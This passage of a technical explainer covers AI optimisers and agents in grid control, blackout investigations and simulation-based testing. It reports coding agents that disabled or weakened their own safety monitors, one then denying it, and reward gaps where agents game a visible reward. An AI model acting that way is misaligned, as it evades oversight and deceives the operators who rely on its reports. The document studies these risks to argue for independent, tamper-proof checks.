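Training improved both scores, but it improved the visible reward more, creating a gap between them. A designer who monitored only the visible reward would have overestimated how well the boat was doing, since completing laps earns a safety score of nearly 50.

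Çağatan and Zhao think the gap arises because a capable model finds an obvious source of reward at once and never tries the safer route, so training has no example of that route to reinforce. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and more precise credit for individual steps did not solve the problem. In a third world, where the visible reward and the safety score were identical, training worked well at every model size. This suggests that the gap came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

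A high safety score could also be accidental. One model scored well on a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, but only because it misidentified the switch-off square as an object to collect.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent, which had been told not to send workplace chat messages, switched off security alerts, while the other removed its monitor and then denied having done so. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

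Control room operators give similar instructions. An operator who tells an agent to stop repeating an alarm wants less noise, but an agent with access to the alarm settings could disable the alarm. If the agent then denied having done so, the lie would be hard to detect for an operator who relied on the agent's own account.

A grid agent would not necessarily have the access those agents had. They worked on software and could control whether their monitors ran. An agent that can only run power-flow studies cannot switch off a protection relay, which acts on its own measurements. Two incidents and a set of toy worlds also do not show how often a grid agent would misbehave.

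### The case for agents as advisers

Rojas and colleagues propose using a language model to interpret the request and choose the tools, a conventional solver to do the calculations, and a separate check to decide whether the result may reach the operator. Their tests support leaving the calculations to the solver. On a 118-node grid, GPT-5.5's estimates of the flow on each line were off by an average of 99 MW when it worked alone. With access to a power-flow program, its answers matched the program's almost exactly.

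In a second test, two models scheduled electric-car charging on 20 days. Without a solver, they left 7.5 and 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as the best possible schedule. This lowered their electricity bills, so they would have looked better on cost alone. With a solver, both matched the best schedule every day. The agent took about 30 seconds, compared with less than a second for the solver alone, but it could also handle requests in ordinary language, explore what-if questions and explain the results. It is therefore better suited to studies and advice than to control that has to act within seconds.

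A solver's check has to include the N-1 rule, just as an optimiser's constraints do. The check cannot detect problems caused by an outage that the agent never examined, so a conventional program, rather than the agent, should run the full list of single outages, which has only 46 entries for the 39-node grid. Repeated attempts also make a check less reliable, for the same reason that searching many switching options makes a pass mark less reliable.

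The checking program can itself be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents agreed on the location of a fault, and the scoring program rejected their correct answer. The benchmark's reference solver had not revealed the error because it used the same faulty code. This is a reason to build the check separately from the agent's tools.

The agent must also be unable to alter the check. Trashchenkov argues that telling an agent not to touch the scoring program is no safeguard, because nothing forces it to obey, and OpenAI's disclosure supports this. In a control room, this would mean denying the agent permission to change line ratings, alarm settings or the checking program, and showing the operator the solver's own output alongside the agent's summary.

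Security rules may limit which models a control room can use. According to Kroposki's slides, US rules for critical infrastructure currently allow no cloud service, and the laboratory wants eGridGPT to run on a utility's own computers, even a laptop. But the smallest models made the most errors in Grid-Agent's tests. A utility with more powerful hardware could run a large open model such as Kimi K2.5, which averaged 0.93 on Trashchenkov's published tasks with one set of supporting software and 0.85 with another.

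## What do real grid disturbances show about automatic control?

In the Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the European frequency drop of January 2019, conventional automatic equipment followed the rules that people had set for it, and the combined effect endangered the grid. No learned optimiser is known to have caused either event. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published investigations of both. Its root-cause diagram for the blackout contains no AI component, and the association traced the 2019 event to a failed telecommunication line and the timing of market schedules.

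### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltages in Spain had grown more variable during the morning. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth, first mainly within the peninsula and then between the peninsula and the rest of the continent. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left less power flowing through more lines. That raises voltage, because each line both produces and absorbs reactive power:

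net reactive power produced = B × V² − X × I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X depend on how the line is built. Halving the current cuts the absorbed part, X × I², to a quarter. By 12:32 the swings had died down and the 400 kV network was below 420 kV, within its limits. The collapse then took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
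| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total at more than 2.5 GW in roughly 78 seconds. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar units reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons. Local networks also drew about 317 MW more from the transmission grid, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off when their voltage rose too high.

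Relays then disconnected customers, as they are meant to when frequency falls. Disconnecting customers also reduces the current in the lines. PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain's April blackout* reports that Spain's energy ministry thought this may have pushed voltage even higher. ENTSO-E's panel found that the emergency schemes worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation.

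### Why falling output raised the voltage

A power plant can manage its reactive power by measuring the grid's voltage and absorbing more when the voltage rises. Spanish rules instead had most renewable plants operate at a fixed power factor, which means that they kept reactive power in a constant ratio to active power whatever the voltage was. Power factor is active power divided by the combined total, √(P² + Q²). The rules allowed values down to 0.98, which corresponds to a ratio of

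Q ÷ P = √(1 − 0.98²) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.2

Plants at this ratio absorb 100 Mvar while producing 500 MW. If the grid loses that output, it also loses the 100 Mvar of absorption, just as its lines become more lightly loaded. *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) reports that many plants were absorbing less than the rules allowed, so the actual loss in those 48 seconds may have been smaller.

The fractional rise in voltage is roughly the lost absorption of reactive power divided by the grid's short-circuit power at that point, which measures how stiff the grid is. At a point with 10,000 MVA, for example, losing 100 Mvar of absorption raises the voltage by about 1%, or 4 kV on a 400 kV network. The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 Mvar when it tripped, and losing that would add about 6.6 kV at such a point. If the next plant's relay is set less than 6.6 kV above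 the voltage before the trip, that plant disconnects too, and losing its absorption raises the voltage at the plant after that.

Spain's voltage limits left little margin for such a rise. Its 400 kV network was allowed to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel also found relays set below the required thresholds, and some that tripped instantly, without a delay to let a brief peak pass.

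Available shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, could have taken up the surplus. Operators in Spain connected and disconnected them by hand, and had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the power swings briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Even much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe, according to the final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

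### Rules that measured compliance by the hour

Spain used settlement data to check each renewable plant's power factor once an hour. The critical 78 seconds are about 2% of an hour, so a plant could comply for the hour without responding to the voltage during them. Morão points out that the rule could also discourage plants from helping to control the voltage, since a plant that absorbed as much reactive power as it could for long enough might breach its hourly limit.

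Conventional power stations instead had to match the grid operator's target for reactive power in at least 75% of hourly samples. The rule did not specify how fast a station had to respond, and missing the target had no financial consequence. Several large stations failed to meet even the 75% requirement.

The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, could tell renewable plants to change their power factor, but according to Morão it sent these instructions by email, and plants had a few days to comply. In Portugal, solar plants larger than 1 MW receive voltage targets automatically and respond in real time. No Portuguese generator tripped before 12:33:18, and the Portuguese grid collapsed only after Spain's generation losses lowered the frequency. Morão takes this as validation of the Portuguese rules, but it is fairly weak evidence because the main trips were in south-western Spain, and nobody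 knows how Portuguese plants would have coped with the voltages there.

### What made the output fall?

ENTSO-E names rapid reductions in output as one cause of the blackout. According to its briefing, when plants with a fixed power factor change their output target quickly, voltage also changes quickly. Some plants had no limit on how fast they could change output, and the effect on the grid was sometimes comparable to switching equipment in or out.

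The briefing gives no reason why the plants reduced their output at 12:32. Many commentators have blamed negative electricity prices, which give solar plants a reason to stop producing. The final report mentions negative prices only as an example of what can cause a rapid reduction, in a general recommendation summarised in Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Power Magazine lists schedule changes and market signals among the possible reasons for a fall in output, but does not link either to this 500 MW reduction. Software maximising the plants' profits may have ordered the reduction, but the investigation did not establish this.

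Missing records make such questions hard to settle. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not find the cause of some early trips because the plants' owners had no fault recordings. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to show the exact order of events.

### Who should have prevented it?

The main parties broadly agree that voltage control failed. Their dispute is about whose job it was to prevent that.

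Red Eléctrica (2026) maintains that it did not fail. It blames power stations that absorbed too little reactive power and at least nine disconnections that it calls incorrect, because the voltage on the transmission network was still within limits. It adds that all the security studies for that day had shown that the system met the required standards, and that the N-1 rule protects against one loss rather than nine. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout does not occur if the conventional stations absorb more reactive power.

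The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for a different analysis, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI, an American research institute, says it does not assign blame, but its observations suggest problems in how the system was planned and run. High voltages had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers in Spain before. On the day of the incident, the number of large stations able to control voltage was the lowest in recent years, and operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. One station had been reported unavailable the previous evening, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it.

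Both accounts are compatible with the simulations. More absorption from the stations already running would have helped, but so would more stations, so evidence for the first remedy does not rule out the second. Red Eléctrica is right that the N-1 rule did not require it to survive nine losses. But rising voltage linked those losses, and a security study that removes one element at a time will not reveal such a cascade unless it also models the relays' actual settings.

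Official bodies have either divided responsibility for the blackout or left it open. A Spanish government inquiry in June 2025 blamed "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, as well as errors at conventional plants, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. The Spanish regulator, CNMC, maintained in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that the rules and tools to secure supply already existed. Its own investigation was still open in March 2026. ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to assign liability. One of its 49 members was from Red Eléctrica, but experts from two unaffected operators led it.

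The blackout also prompted an argument about renewable energy. Chris Rosslowe of Ember, an energy think tank, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Enlit that Spain's reliance on renewables was not the cause. The panel criticises how Spanish rules made renewable plants operate, and recommends switching them to voltage control wherever possible. The generation mix still mattered under the old rules, because abundant solar power displaced conventional stations that were supposed to control voltage.

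### The frozen measurement of January 2019

The European grid came through its January 2019 disturbance without a blackout, but a controller had by then been acting on a false reading for more than a day. The controller belonged to TenneT's German company. It was a form of automatic generation control. For each control area, the error that such a controller tries to keep at zero is

(actual exports − scheduled exports) + K × (frequency − 50)

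where K is the response expected from the area's generators, in MW per hertz. A positive error indicates a surplus, so the controller reduces generation.

According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a telecommunication line failed at 13:25 on 9 January, and the readings for four lines between Germany and Austria froze at a total export of 723 MW. German wind output then dropped from 34 GW to as little as 4 GW, and the real flow reversed, with Germany importing up to 330 MW on those lines. The controller therefore overestimated exports by up to about 1,000 MW. It calculated a false surplus and reduced generation until the calculated error was zero, which left its area short of power.

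The same formula explains why the neighbouring areas did not make up the shortage. When frequency is low, generators everywhere raise their output slightly, so each neighbour exports more than it had scheduled. These extra exports cancel the negative frequency term, so the neighbour's error stays near zero. Engineers designed the formula this way so that the area with the shortage corrects it, but that area's controller showed no shortage.

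Continental Europe's generators respond with about 27,000 MW per hertz, so a 1,000 MW error lowers frequency by roughly 0.037 Hz. The observed deviation averaged 0.03 Hz and reached about 0.06 Hz at times, when other imbalances may have contributed. Operators had no alarm for deviations smaller than 0.05 Hz. The grid's coordination centres noticed the problem only after about 20 hours. When they added up the areas' reported errors, the total was a surplus, which was inconsistent with the low frequency.

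TenneT's safeguards also failed. The controller received a main reading and a backup, but both were copies of the same frozen measurement, so the readings agreed when staff checked them on the afternoon of 10 January. That night, staff telephoned neighbouring operators to compare flows. Those matched too, because staff were reading values from a measuring point that did not supply the controller. The next morning, 44 hours after the line had failed, they found the fault by comparing the controller's inputs with the actual line flows.

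### Schedules that change on the hour

A second cause of the low frequency was the normal operation of the electricity market. Companies traded in hourly blocks, so many power stations changed their output around the hour, while demand changed gradually. Suppose demand falls steadily by 6,000 MW between 20:30 and 21:30, and generation follows hourly schedules that match average demand. At 21:00 generation drops by 6,000 MW, but demand has fallen by only 3,000 MW. A 3,000 MW surplus just before the hour becomes a 3,000 MW shortage just after it, enough to lower frequency by about 0.11 Hz. Continental Europe keeps 3,000 MW of fast reserve for sudden losses, and the shortage would use a little over half of it, because the reserve reaches full output at a deviation of 0.2 Hz. Real power stations take several minutes to change their output, so the change is less abrupt than in this example.

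ENTSO-E calls these events deterministic frequency deviations, and they occur every day. On 10 January one of them coincided with the effect of the frozen reading. At 21:02 frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the lowest since 2006. An automatic scheme in France disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance, and frequency recovered. In Serbia, control-room staff had noticed the falling frequency and kept a 300 MW pumped-storage unit generating instead of disconnecting it as planned.

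The grid kept running during the event, but it was not in a safe state. The later investigation found that nearly all the fast reserve was in use at the time, and that the system could not have withstood another large disturbance without cutting off more customers. ENTSO-E's first public statement on the event, *Frequency drop in Continental Europe* (2019), had said that security of supply was never in danger.

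Eurelectric (2019), the European association of power companies, objected to how much of the blame fell on the market. It argued that the schedule changes only aggravated the event and that the frozen measurement was the actual cause. The figures support the explanation that both contributed. If the frozen reading accounted for about 0.06 Hz of the drop, the schedule change alone would have taken frequency to about 49.87 Hz, which is low but not exceptional, and the frozen reading alone would have left it near 49.94 Hz.

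ENTSO-E recommended automatic detection of frozen values and work on the hourly steps. The wider problem has persisted. Continental Europe missed its frequency quality target in 2023, partly because of long-lasting deviations, according to ENTSO-E.

### What the two events say about optimisers

Like other feedback controllers, a fixed-power-factor controller counts as a simple optimiser. The Spanish controllers could meet their objective perfectly while the voltage rose, because the objective did not include voltage. The blackout is therefore real-world evidence that leaving a quantity out of an objective can contribute to the collapse of a national grid, but it does not show how learned controllers behave. A learned controller rewarded for hourly compliance would have had no more incentive to respond within seconds. One rewarded for holding the voltage steady might have helped, but if its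 training simulator had modelled relays as following the rules, it would have been trained on plants that stayed connected at voltages that tripped the real ones.

The market also contributed to the blackout, though less directly. It selects power stations mainly on cost, and Red Eléctrica then works out how many conventional stations must run to control voltage (Red Eléctrica, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*, 2025). Safety therefore depended on a constraint that people added after the optimisation, and the dispute over planning is largely about whether they required enough stations. The blackout is not an argument for less automation, because manual switching was too slow and the panel recommends automatic control of the reactors.

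The 2019 event more closely resembles the model errors that can mislead any optimiser. TenneT's controller had a sensible objective and worked correctly, but its input was false. A mathematical program or a learned policy could have made the same mistake with the same reading, although the event does not show whether either would have made it worse. The hourly steps resemble batteries herding on an imbalance price, except that a shared timetable, rather than a price, coordinated the power stations.

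## How much can simulation and testing reveal before deployment?

The failures that testing reveals depend on what the simulator can represent, which scenarios the testers run and what they measure. Grid2Op, a leading simulator for learned line-switching policies, calculates the state of the grid once every five simulated minutes. The voltage collapse in Spain took less than 90 seconds. A collapse that fast could begin and end between two calculations, so a policy could pass every test in Grid2Op and still cause such a collapse.

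### What each kind of simulator can show

Grid2Op is a steady-state simulator. At each step it solves the full AC power-flow equations for the current demand, generation and network layout, giving the flows and voltages once everything has settled. A line that stays overloaded for about three steps disconnects, and the next calculation moves its flow to other lines. Grid2Op can therefore show a cascade of overloads that unfolds over a quarter of an hour or more. By default, a policy may change only one substation per step. Fabrizio (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this limit to the risk that simultaneous changes interact unpredictably. Tests under the default rule cannot show those interactions.

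A steady-state simulator cannot show an oscillation either, because it calculates where the grid would settle without checking whether it would settle. Engineers often approximate a swing in the power on a line, t seconds after a small disturbance, as

swing = A × e^(σt) × cos(ωt)

where A is the initial size, ω sets how quickly the power goes back and forth, and σ determines whether the swing dies away or grows. If σ is −0.1 per second, a 10 MW swing shrinks to 0.1 MW in 46 seconds. If σ is +0.1, it reaches 1,000 MW in the same time, unless relays trip first. The power swings around the same settled value in both cases, and a steady-state simulator calculates only that value. If an optimiser changed some inverter settings and so turned σ from −0.1 to +0.1, the test result would not change.

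Other simulators use shorter time steps, at a higher computing cost.

| Simulator | Typical time step | Failures it can show | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state power flow | Minutes | Overloads, slow cascades, settled voltages out of range | Swings and the timing of relays |
| Model of swings over seconds | Milliseconds | Frequency drops, growing swings, voltage collapse | Very fast interactions between inverters |
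| Detailed waveform model | Microseconds | Unstable inverter controls, brief voltage peaks | Slow events, because long runs take too much computing |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Set by the simulated grid, in real time | Delays, software errors and lost signals in the real controller | Rare events, because testing is slow |

*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) lists several simulators built for learned controllers. Andes_gym covers frequency and voltage control, and RLGC covers emergency actions such as disconnecting customers when voltage is low.

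A waveform model calculates the alternating voltages and currents instead of their average over a cycle. With steps of 50 microseconds, it takes six million steps to simulate five minutes, which Grid2Op covers in one step. Engineers therefore tend to use waveform models for only a few seconds of operation in part of a grid.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller, running its final software, to a simulated grid that runs in real time. The rig converts simulated voltages and currents into the signals that real instruments would send, and the controller's commands change the simulated grid. Engineers could freeze one of those signals, as happened to TenneT's controller in 2019, and check whether an alarm goes off, but only if they think of that test. The simulated grid can also differ from the real one, for example in its relay settings.

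### The L2RPN competitions

The best-known tests in Grid2Op are the L2RPN competitions. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the second 2020 round. In the robustness track, one of two, policies ran a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines through 24 separate weeks, two from each month. A score of −100 meant an immediate blackout, 0 meant matching a policy that never acts, and 80 meant avoiding a blackout all week. The last 20 points were for reducing operating costs.

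During these weeks, an automated opponent disconnected one line for four hours at a random time each day, favouring lines that were more heavily loaded than usual (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*). It chose from only ten of the 59 lines, so a policy could score well even if losing one of the other 49 lines, or a generator, would have caused a blackout.

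A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with 59.26 points, ahead of Huawei with 46.89. A conventional expert system scored about 25. Every entry failed in nine of the 24 weeks, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is higher. Marot and colleagues judged that four of those nine weeks were difficult but feasible with switching alone, three also required changes to generation, and two were nearly impossible with the actions available. The failures therefore came from both weak policies and grids that were very hard to save.

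In one December week, Baidu's policy kept the grid running after the loss of a major line by taking 20 actions in four hours, some in sequences too long for human operators to study. It then failed to keep the grid running after another attack that, according to Marot and colleagues, a human could most probably have handled. That judgement is uncertain because they also list this week as one of the two nearly impossible weeks.

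The adaptability track used a grid with 118 substations and varied the share of renewable energy. Baidu won again, with 51.06 points. There were seven weeks that no entry survived, all with renewable shares of 27% or 32%. The 32% share was just outside the 10% to 30% range in the training data, but three of the seven weeks began with so many overloads that it appeared no policy could survive them.

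The top ten entries in each track all simulated possible actions before choosing one. These simulations relied on forecasts but otherwise used the same grid model as the test, so the policies hardly faced the model errors that an optimiser would meet on a real grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), which tests a safety filter in Grid2Op, notes that real-world deployment would need fast and reliable surrogates or cautious approximations.

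Training against the opponent appears to have helped. Omnes and colleagues ran four leading policies with and without it:

| Policy | Trained with the opponent | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first in the robustness track | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China, third | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| An entry from spring 2020 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |

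The policy with no earlier exposure to the opponent lost two-thirds of its score. Omnes and colleagues do not draw a firm conclusion from this, because it is only one policy and the teams also differed in their methods.

Luck also affects the scores. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) tested improved versions of Huawei's entry on the same 24 weeks with 30 random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random choices. The learned policy averaged 49.1 points, with a standard deviation of 4.1 between seeds. A rule-based version averaged 48.9, too small a difference to show which was better. The 2.3-point gap between second and third place in the robustness track is also smaller than that standard deviation. The learned policy survived with all 30 seeds in only four of the 24 weeks, so surviving a week once is weak evidence that a policy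 would survive it again.

### RL2Grid and its multi-agent successor

L2RPN entries are hard to compare because each team chose its own inputs and list of actions. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) therefore standardised the test, with help from the grid operators RTE (France), National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany). It has 39 tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. The policy changes the network's layout in 32 tasks and the output of generators and batteries in the other seven. Each run lasts a month, and the main score is the share of that month for which the grid keeps working.

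The researchers tested standard learning algorithms with and without rules based on operators' practice. One rule was to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit. Another restored the original layout when the grid was calm. These are the best results on four of the grids, using the easiest version of each switching task:

| Grid | Switching, no added rules | Switching, with rules | Generator control |
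|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 17% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 6% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 15% | 19% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with opponent | 7% | 28% | 25% |

A policy that almost never fails on the smallest grid may still fail often on the larger ones, where even the best policies lasted about eight days out of a month. The researchers limited training to 48 hours and used basic algorithms, so learning could achieve better results than these.

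Real grids have several operators, each responsible for one area. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to teams of policies that each control part of the grid and may see only that part. On the 14-substation grid, the best team kept the grid running for 79% of the time over two years of test data, compared with 38% for a single policy that saw the whole grid and 18% for doing nothing. On the 118-substation grid, the same method failed at switching. Generator control was easier there, with a single policy keeping the grid running for 67% of the time and a team for 58%.

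The paper gives four reasons for the failures on larger grids. Useful sequences of switching actions are extremely rare among tens of thousands of possibilities. Actions that relieve lines in one area often overload lines far away, which did not happen on the small grid. Overload penalties arrive late and apply to the whole team, so a policy can't easily learn which of its actions caused them. An early mistake can leave the grid beyond recovery, because a policy must wait before using the same switches and lines again.

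The rule of doing nothing while lines are below their limits had raised the survival of single policies in RL2Grid, but it reduced the teams' survival to about 20%. Marchesini and colleagues think it left the teams too few opportunities to practise coordinated changes. A safeguard that works for one optimiser therefore needs to be tested again when several share the grid.

### What a clean record proves

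Suppose a policy passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate per test is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 clean episodes, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, or about seven blackouts a year if each episode represents a week. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean tests, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so reaching 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 tests.

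Thirty thousand weeks is about 575 years of operation. A steady-state simulator can feasibly cover that much. The L2RPN organisers allowed entries 30 minutes of computing time for the 24 weeks, and at that speed one computer would finish in about 26 days. A single hardware-in-the-loop rig runs in real time and would need all 575 years, so such rigs can check particular events but cannot establish a low failure rate.

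The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real operation. Running each of 24 weeks with 30 seeds gives 720 results but only 24 patterns of demand and weather, so it provides less evidence than 720 different weeks would. If the simulator leaves out oscillations, clean runs provide no evidence about them, however many there are. If developers retrain the policy, the count starts again because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

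Reusing the same tests weakens the evidence further, because developers who try many policies will eventually find one that passes by luck. L2RPN entrants made more than 2,700 submissions in the stage when they could see their scores. The organisers therefore decided the final ranking on hidden scenarios, where one team lost 10 points. Marot and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the team had tuned its policy to the earlier scenarios.

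### How testers look for rare failures

Testers can avoid waiting for rare failures by keeping a library of difficult scenarios, such as winter peaks, planned outages and past disturbances. The L2RPN weeks are a small example. Testers can then test every new version of an optimiser against known dangers, but the library contains only situations that someone has thought of or seen. An optimiser's pass rate on the library also does not estimate its failure rate in service, because testers chose many of the cases for their difficulty.

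An adversarial search looks for the disturbance that most harms a particular controller's performance. Pan and colleagues trained an attacker, a policy that chooses which power line to disconnect, and rewarded it for reducing the controller's reward. One of their targets was Baidu's winning policy, which they tested on ten scenarios of up to 864 steps, or three days. The attacker could disconnect a line about every four hours.

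| How the test chose lines to disconnect | Average survival | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| No disconnections | 864 steps | 3 days |
| At random | 104 steps | About 9 hours |
| At random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 155 steps | About 13 hours |
| By the trained adversary | 7 steps | 35 minutes |

The policy never failed when no lines were disconnected, but the adversary could usually cause a blackout by removing a single line. The random disconnections were also more frequent than the competition's one per day, which partly explains why the policy did so much worse than expected from its competition score.

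The adversary could choose from about a sixth of the lines, after the researchers had excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. Some of the remaining blackouts may still have been unavoidable. Testers can check this by running other controllers from the same starting point, or by searching the possible actions for one that would have prevented the blackout.

An adversary trained against one policy can also expose weaknesses in another. Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against the winner of the spring 2020 contest, and it also reduced the third-placed policy's survival from 451 steps to 98. A grid operator could therefore use such an adversary to test a supplier's policy without seeing its code. But an adversary that finds no weaknesses may not have been trained well enough. One trained against a much weaker policy reduced the spring winner's survival from 790 steps to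 444, while one trained against the winner itself reduced it to 18.

Adversarial search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would occur. Importance sampling estimates the frequency. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then multiply each result by a weight that corrects for this:

weight = real probability of the condition ÷ its probability in the tests

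Suppose severe storms occur on one day in 1,000, and a policy lets the grid collapse on 20% of storm days but never on other days. The true failure rate is 0.0002 per day. A test of 1,000 ordinary days would include about one storm and probably no failures. If the testers make half of the 1,000 days stormy, they see about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of storms divided by their frequency in the test, which is 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002 per day, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 550,000 days to be as precise.

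This precision applies only to failures in storms. With no failures in 500 simulated calm days, the failure rate on calm days could still be as high as 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimate for storms. A weakness on quiet nights, when voltage tends to be high, could easily go unnoticed. The storm estimate also depends on knowing how often storms occur. If the true figure is three in 1,000, the failure rate is three times as high. An adversarial search can help by showing testers which conditions to simulate more often.

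### Scoring safety separately from the reward

If a test reports only the reward, or another score that combines safety with cost, low costs can hide a blackout. In the comparison by Omnes and colleagues, the State Grid of China policy scored highest without the opponent, at 73.73, even though it had a blackout in one scenario. It made up the lost points by reducing energy losses.

A grid can also survive a test without being in a safe state, so Omnes and colleagues added a separate N-1 score. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines that the opponent could disconnect and checked whether any other line became overloaded. They gave 95% of the weight to the worst fifth of these outages. A grid that withstood nine of the ten losses would score 90% on a simple average but about 22% on this measure.

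Baidu's policy scored well above the others on the N-1 measure. Huawei's did little better than a simple program that only reconnects lines, although it had beaten that program by 52.42 to 10.76 in the test with the opponent. Huawei's policy was apparently good at recovering from the loss of a line but little better than the simple program at preparing for one. A grid that depends on the policy to recover does not meet the N-1 rule, and it would be at risk if the policy failed when a line tripped.

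RL2Grid counts two kinds of safety violation separately from the reward: overloaded lines, and failures to supply customers or keep the grid connected. These counts revealed that policies trained with explicit limits broke the overload limit more severely than policies trained without them, the opposite of what someone who knew only the training method would probably have expected. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the limits made the task too hard to learn.

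Even a separate count of violations can mislead if a blackout ends the test. Suppose one policy runs the grid for 28 days with 28 brief overloads, and another has two overloads in one day and then causes a blackout. The second has fewer violations in total but twice as many per day. In MARL2GRID-TR, teams trained with limits had promising violation counts but kept the 14-substation grid running for at most 19% of the time. Testers therefore need to report violations per hour of operation and count the blackout as a failure.

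Counting near misses also helps, because they are more common than blackouts and a short test can measure their rate more precisely. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, plots reward against the number of violations on a grid with six substations, where a violation is recorded whenever a line exceeds 95% of its capacity. Near misses are useful only if they predict the failures that matter, and keeping every line below 95% does not ensure that the grid meets the N-1 rule.

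Language-model agents need separate scores too. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) tested agents that managed household energy before, during and after simulated power cuts, with 15 random seeds. With six of the models, automatically refining the agents' instructions made the agents better at managing electric cars but worse at supplying critical needs, a trade-off that a combined score could have hidden. The agents' logs also showed failures that a score alone would not explain. Some agents recognised a problem but did nothing, and some trusted their own earlier reports instead of checking the devices' history.

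### Including the other optimisers

Testing one optimiser against recorded prices assumes that nothing else reacts to what it does. In the earlier example with 300 MW of batteries, such a test would show each battery profiting by helping the grid, but it would never show the overshoot, because recorded prices do not change when the batteries respond. The Belgian market simulation avoided this problem by recalculating the price after each response.

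A realistic test has to include many copies of the optimiser, competing optimisers, the grid operator's reserves and the delay before each receives new information. Eichelbeck and colleagues designed CommonPower so that learned and conventional controllers can run in the same simulation. They note that when several policies learn at once, each faces a "moving target", because the best response changes as the others learn. A fleet of optimisers that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June because a competitor has updated its software.

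MARL2GRID-TR includes several policies that all receive the same reward, so it can show poor coordination between operators with the same goal, but not the behaviour of battery owners who profit at the grid's expense. To study such owners, testers have to give each simulated owner its own objective.

Grid operators rarely know which control software each company uses, as the 2024 oscillations in the Netherlands showed, so they have to test a range of possibilities, and the number of tests grows quickly. If five companies might each use one of three control methods, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure for each combination, or about 73,000 in total.

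## What can be proved about the commands an optimiser will issue?

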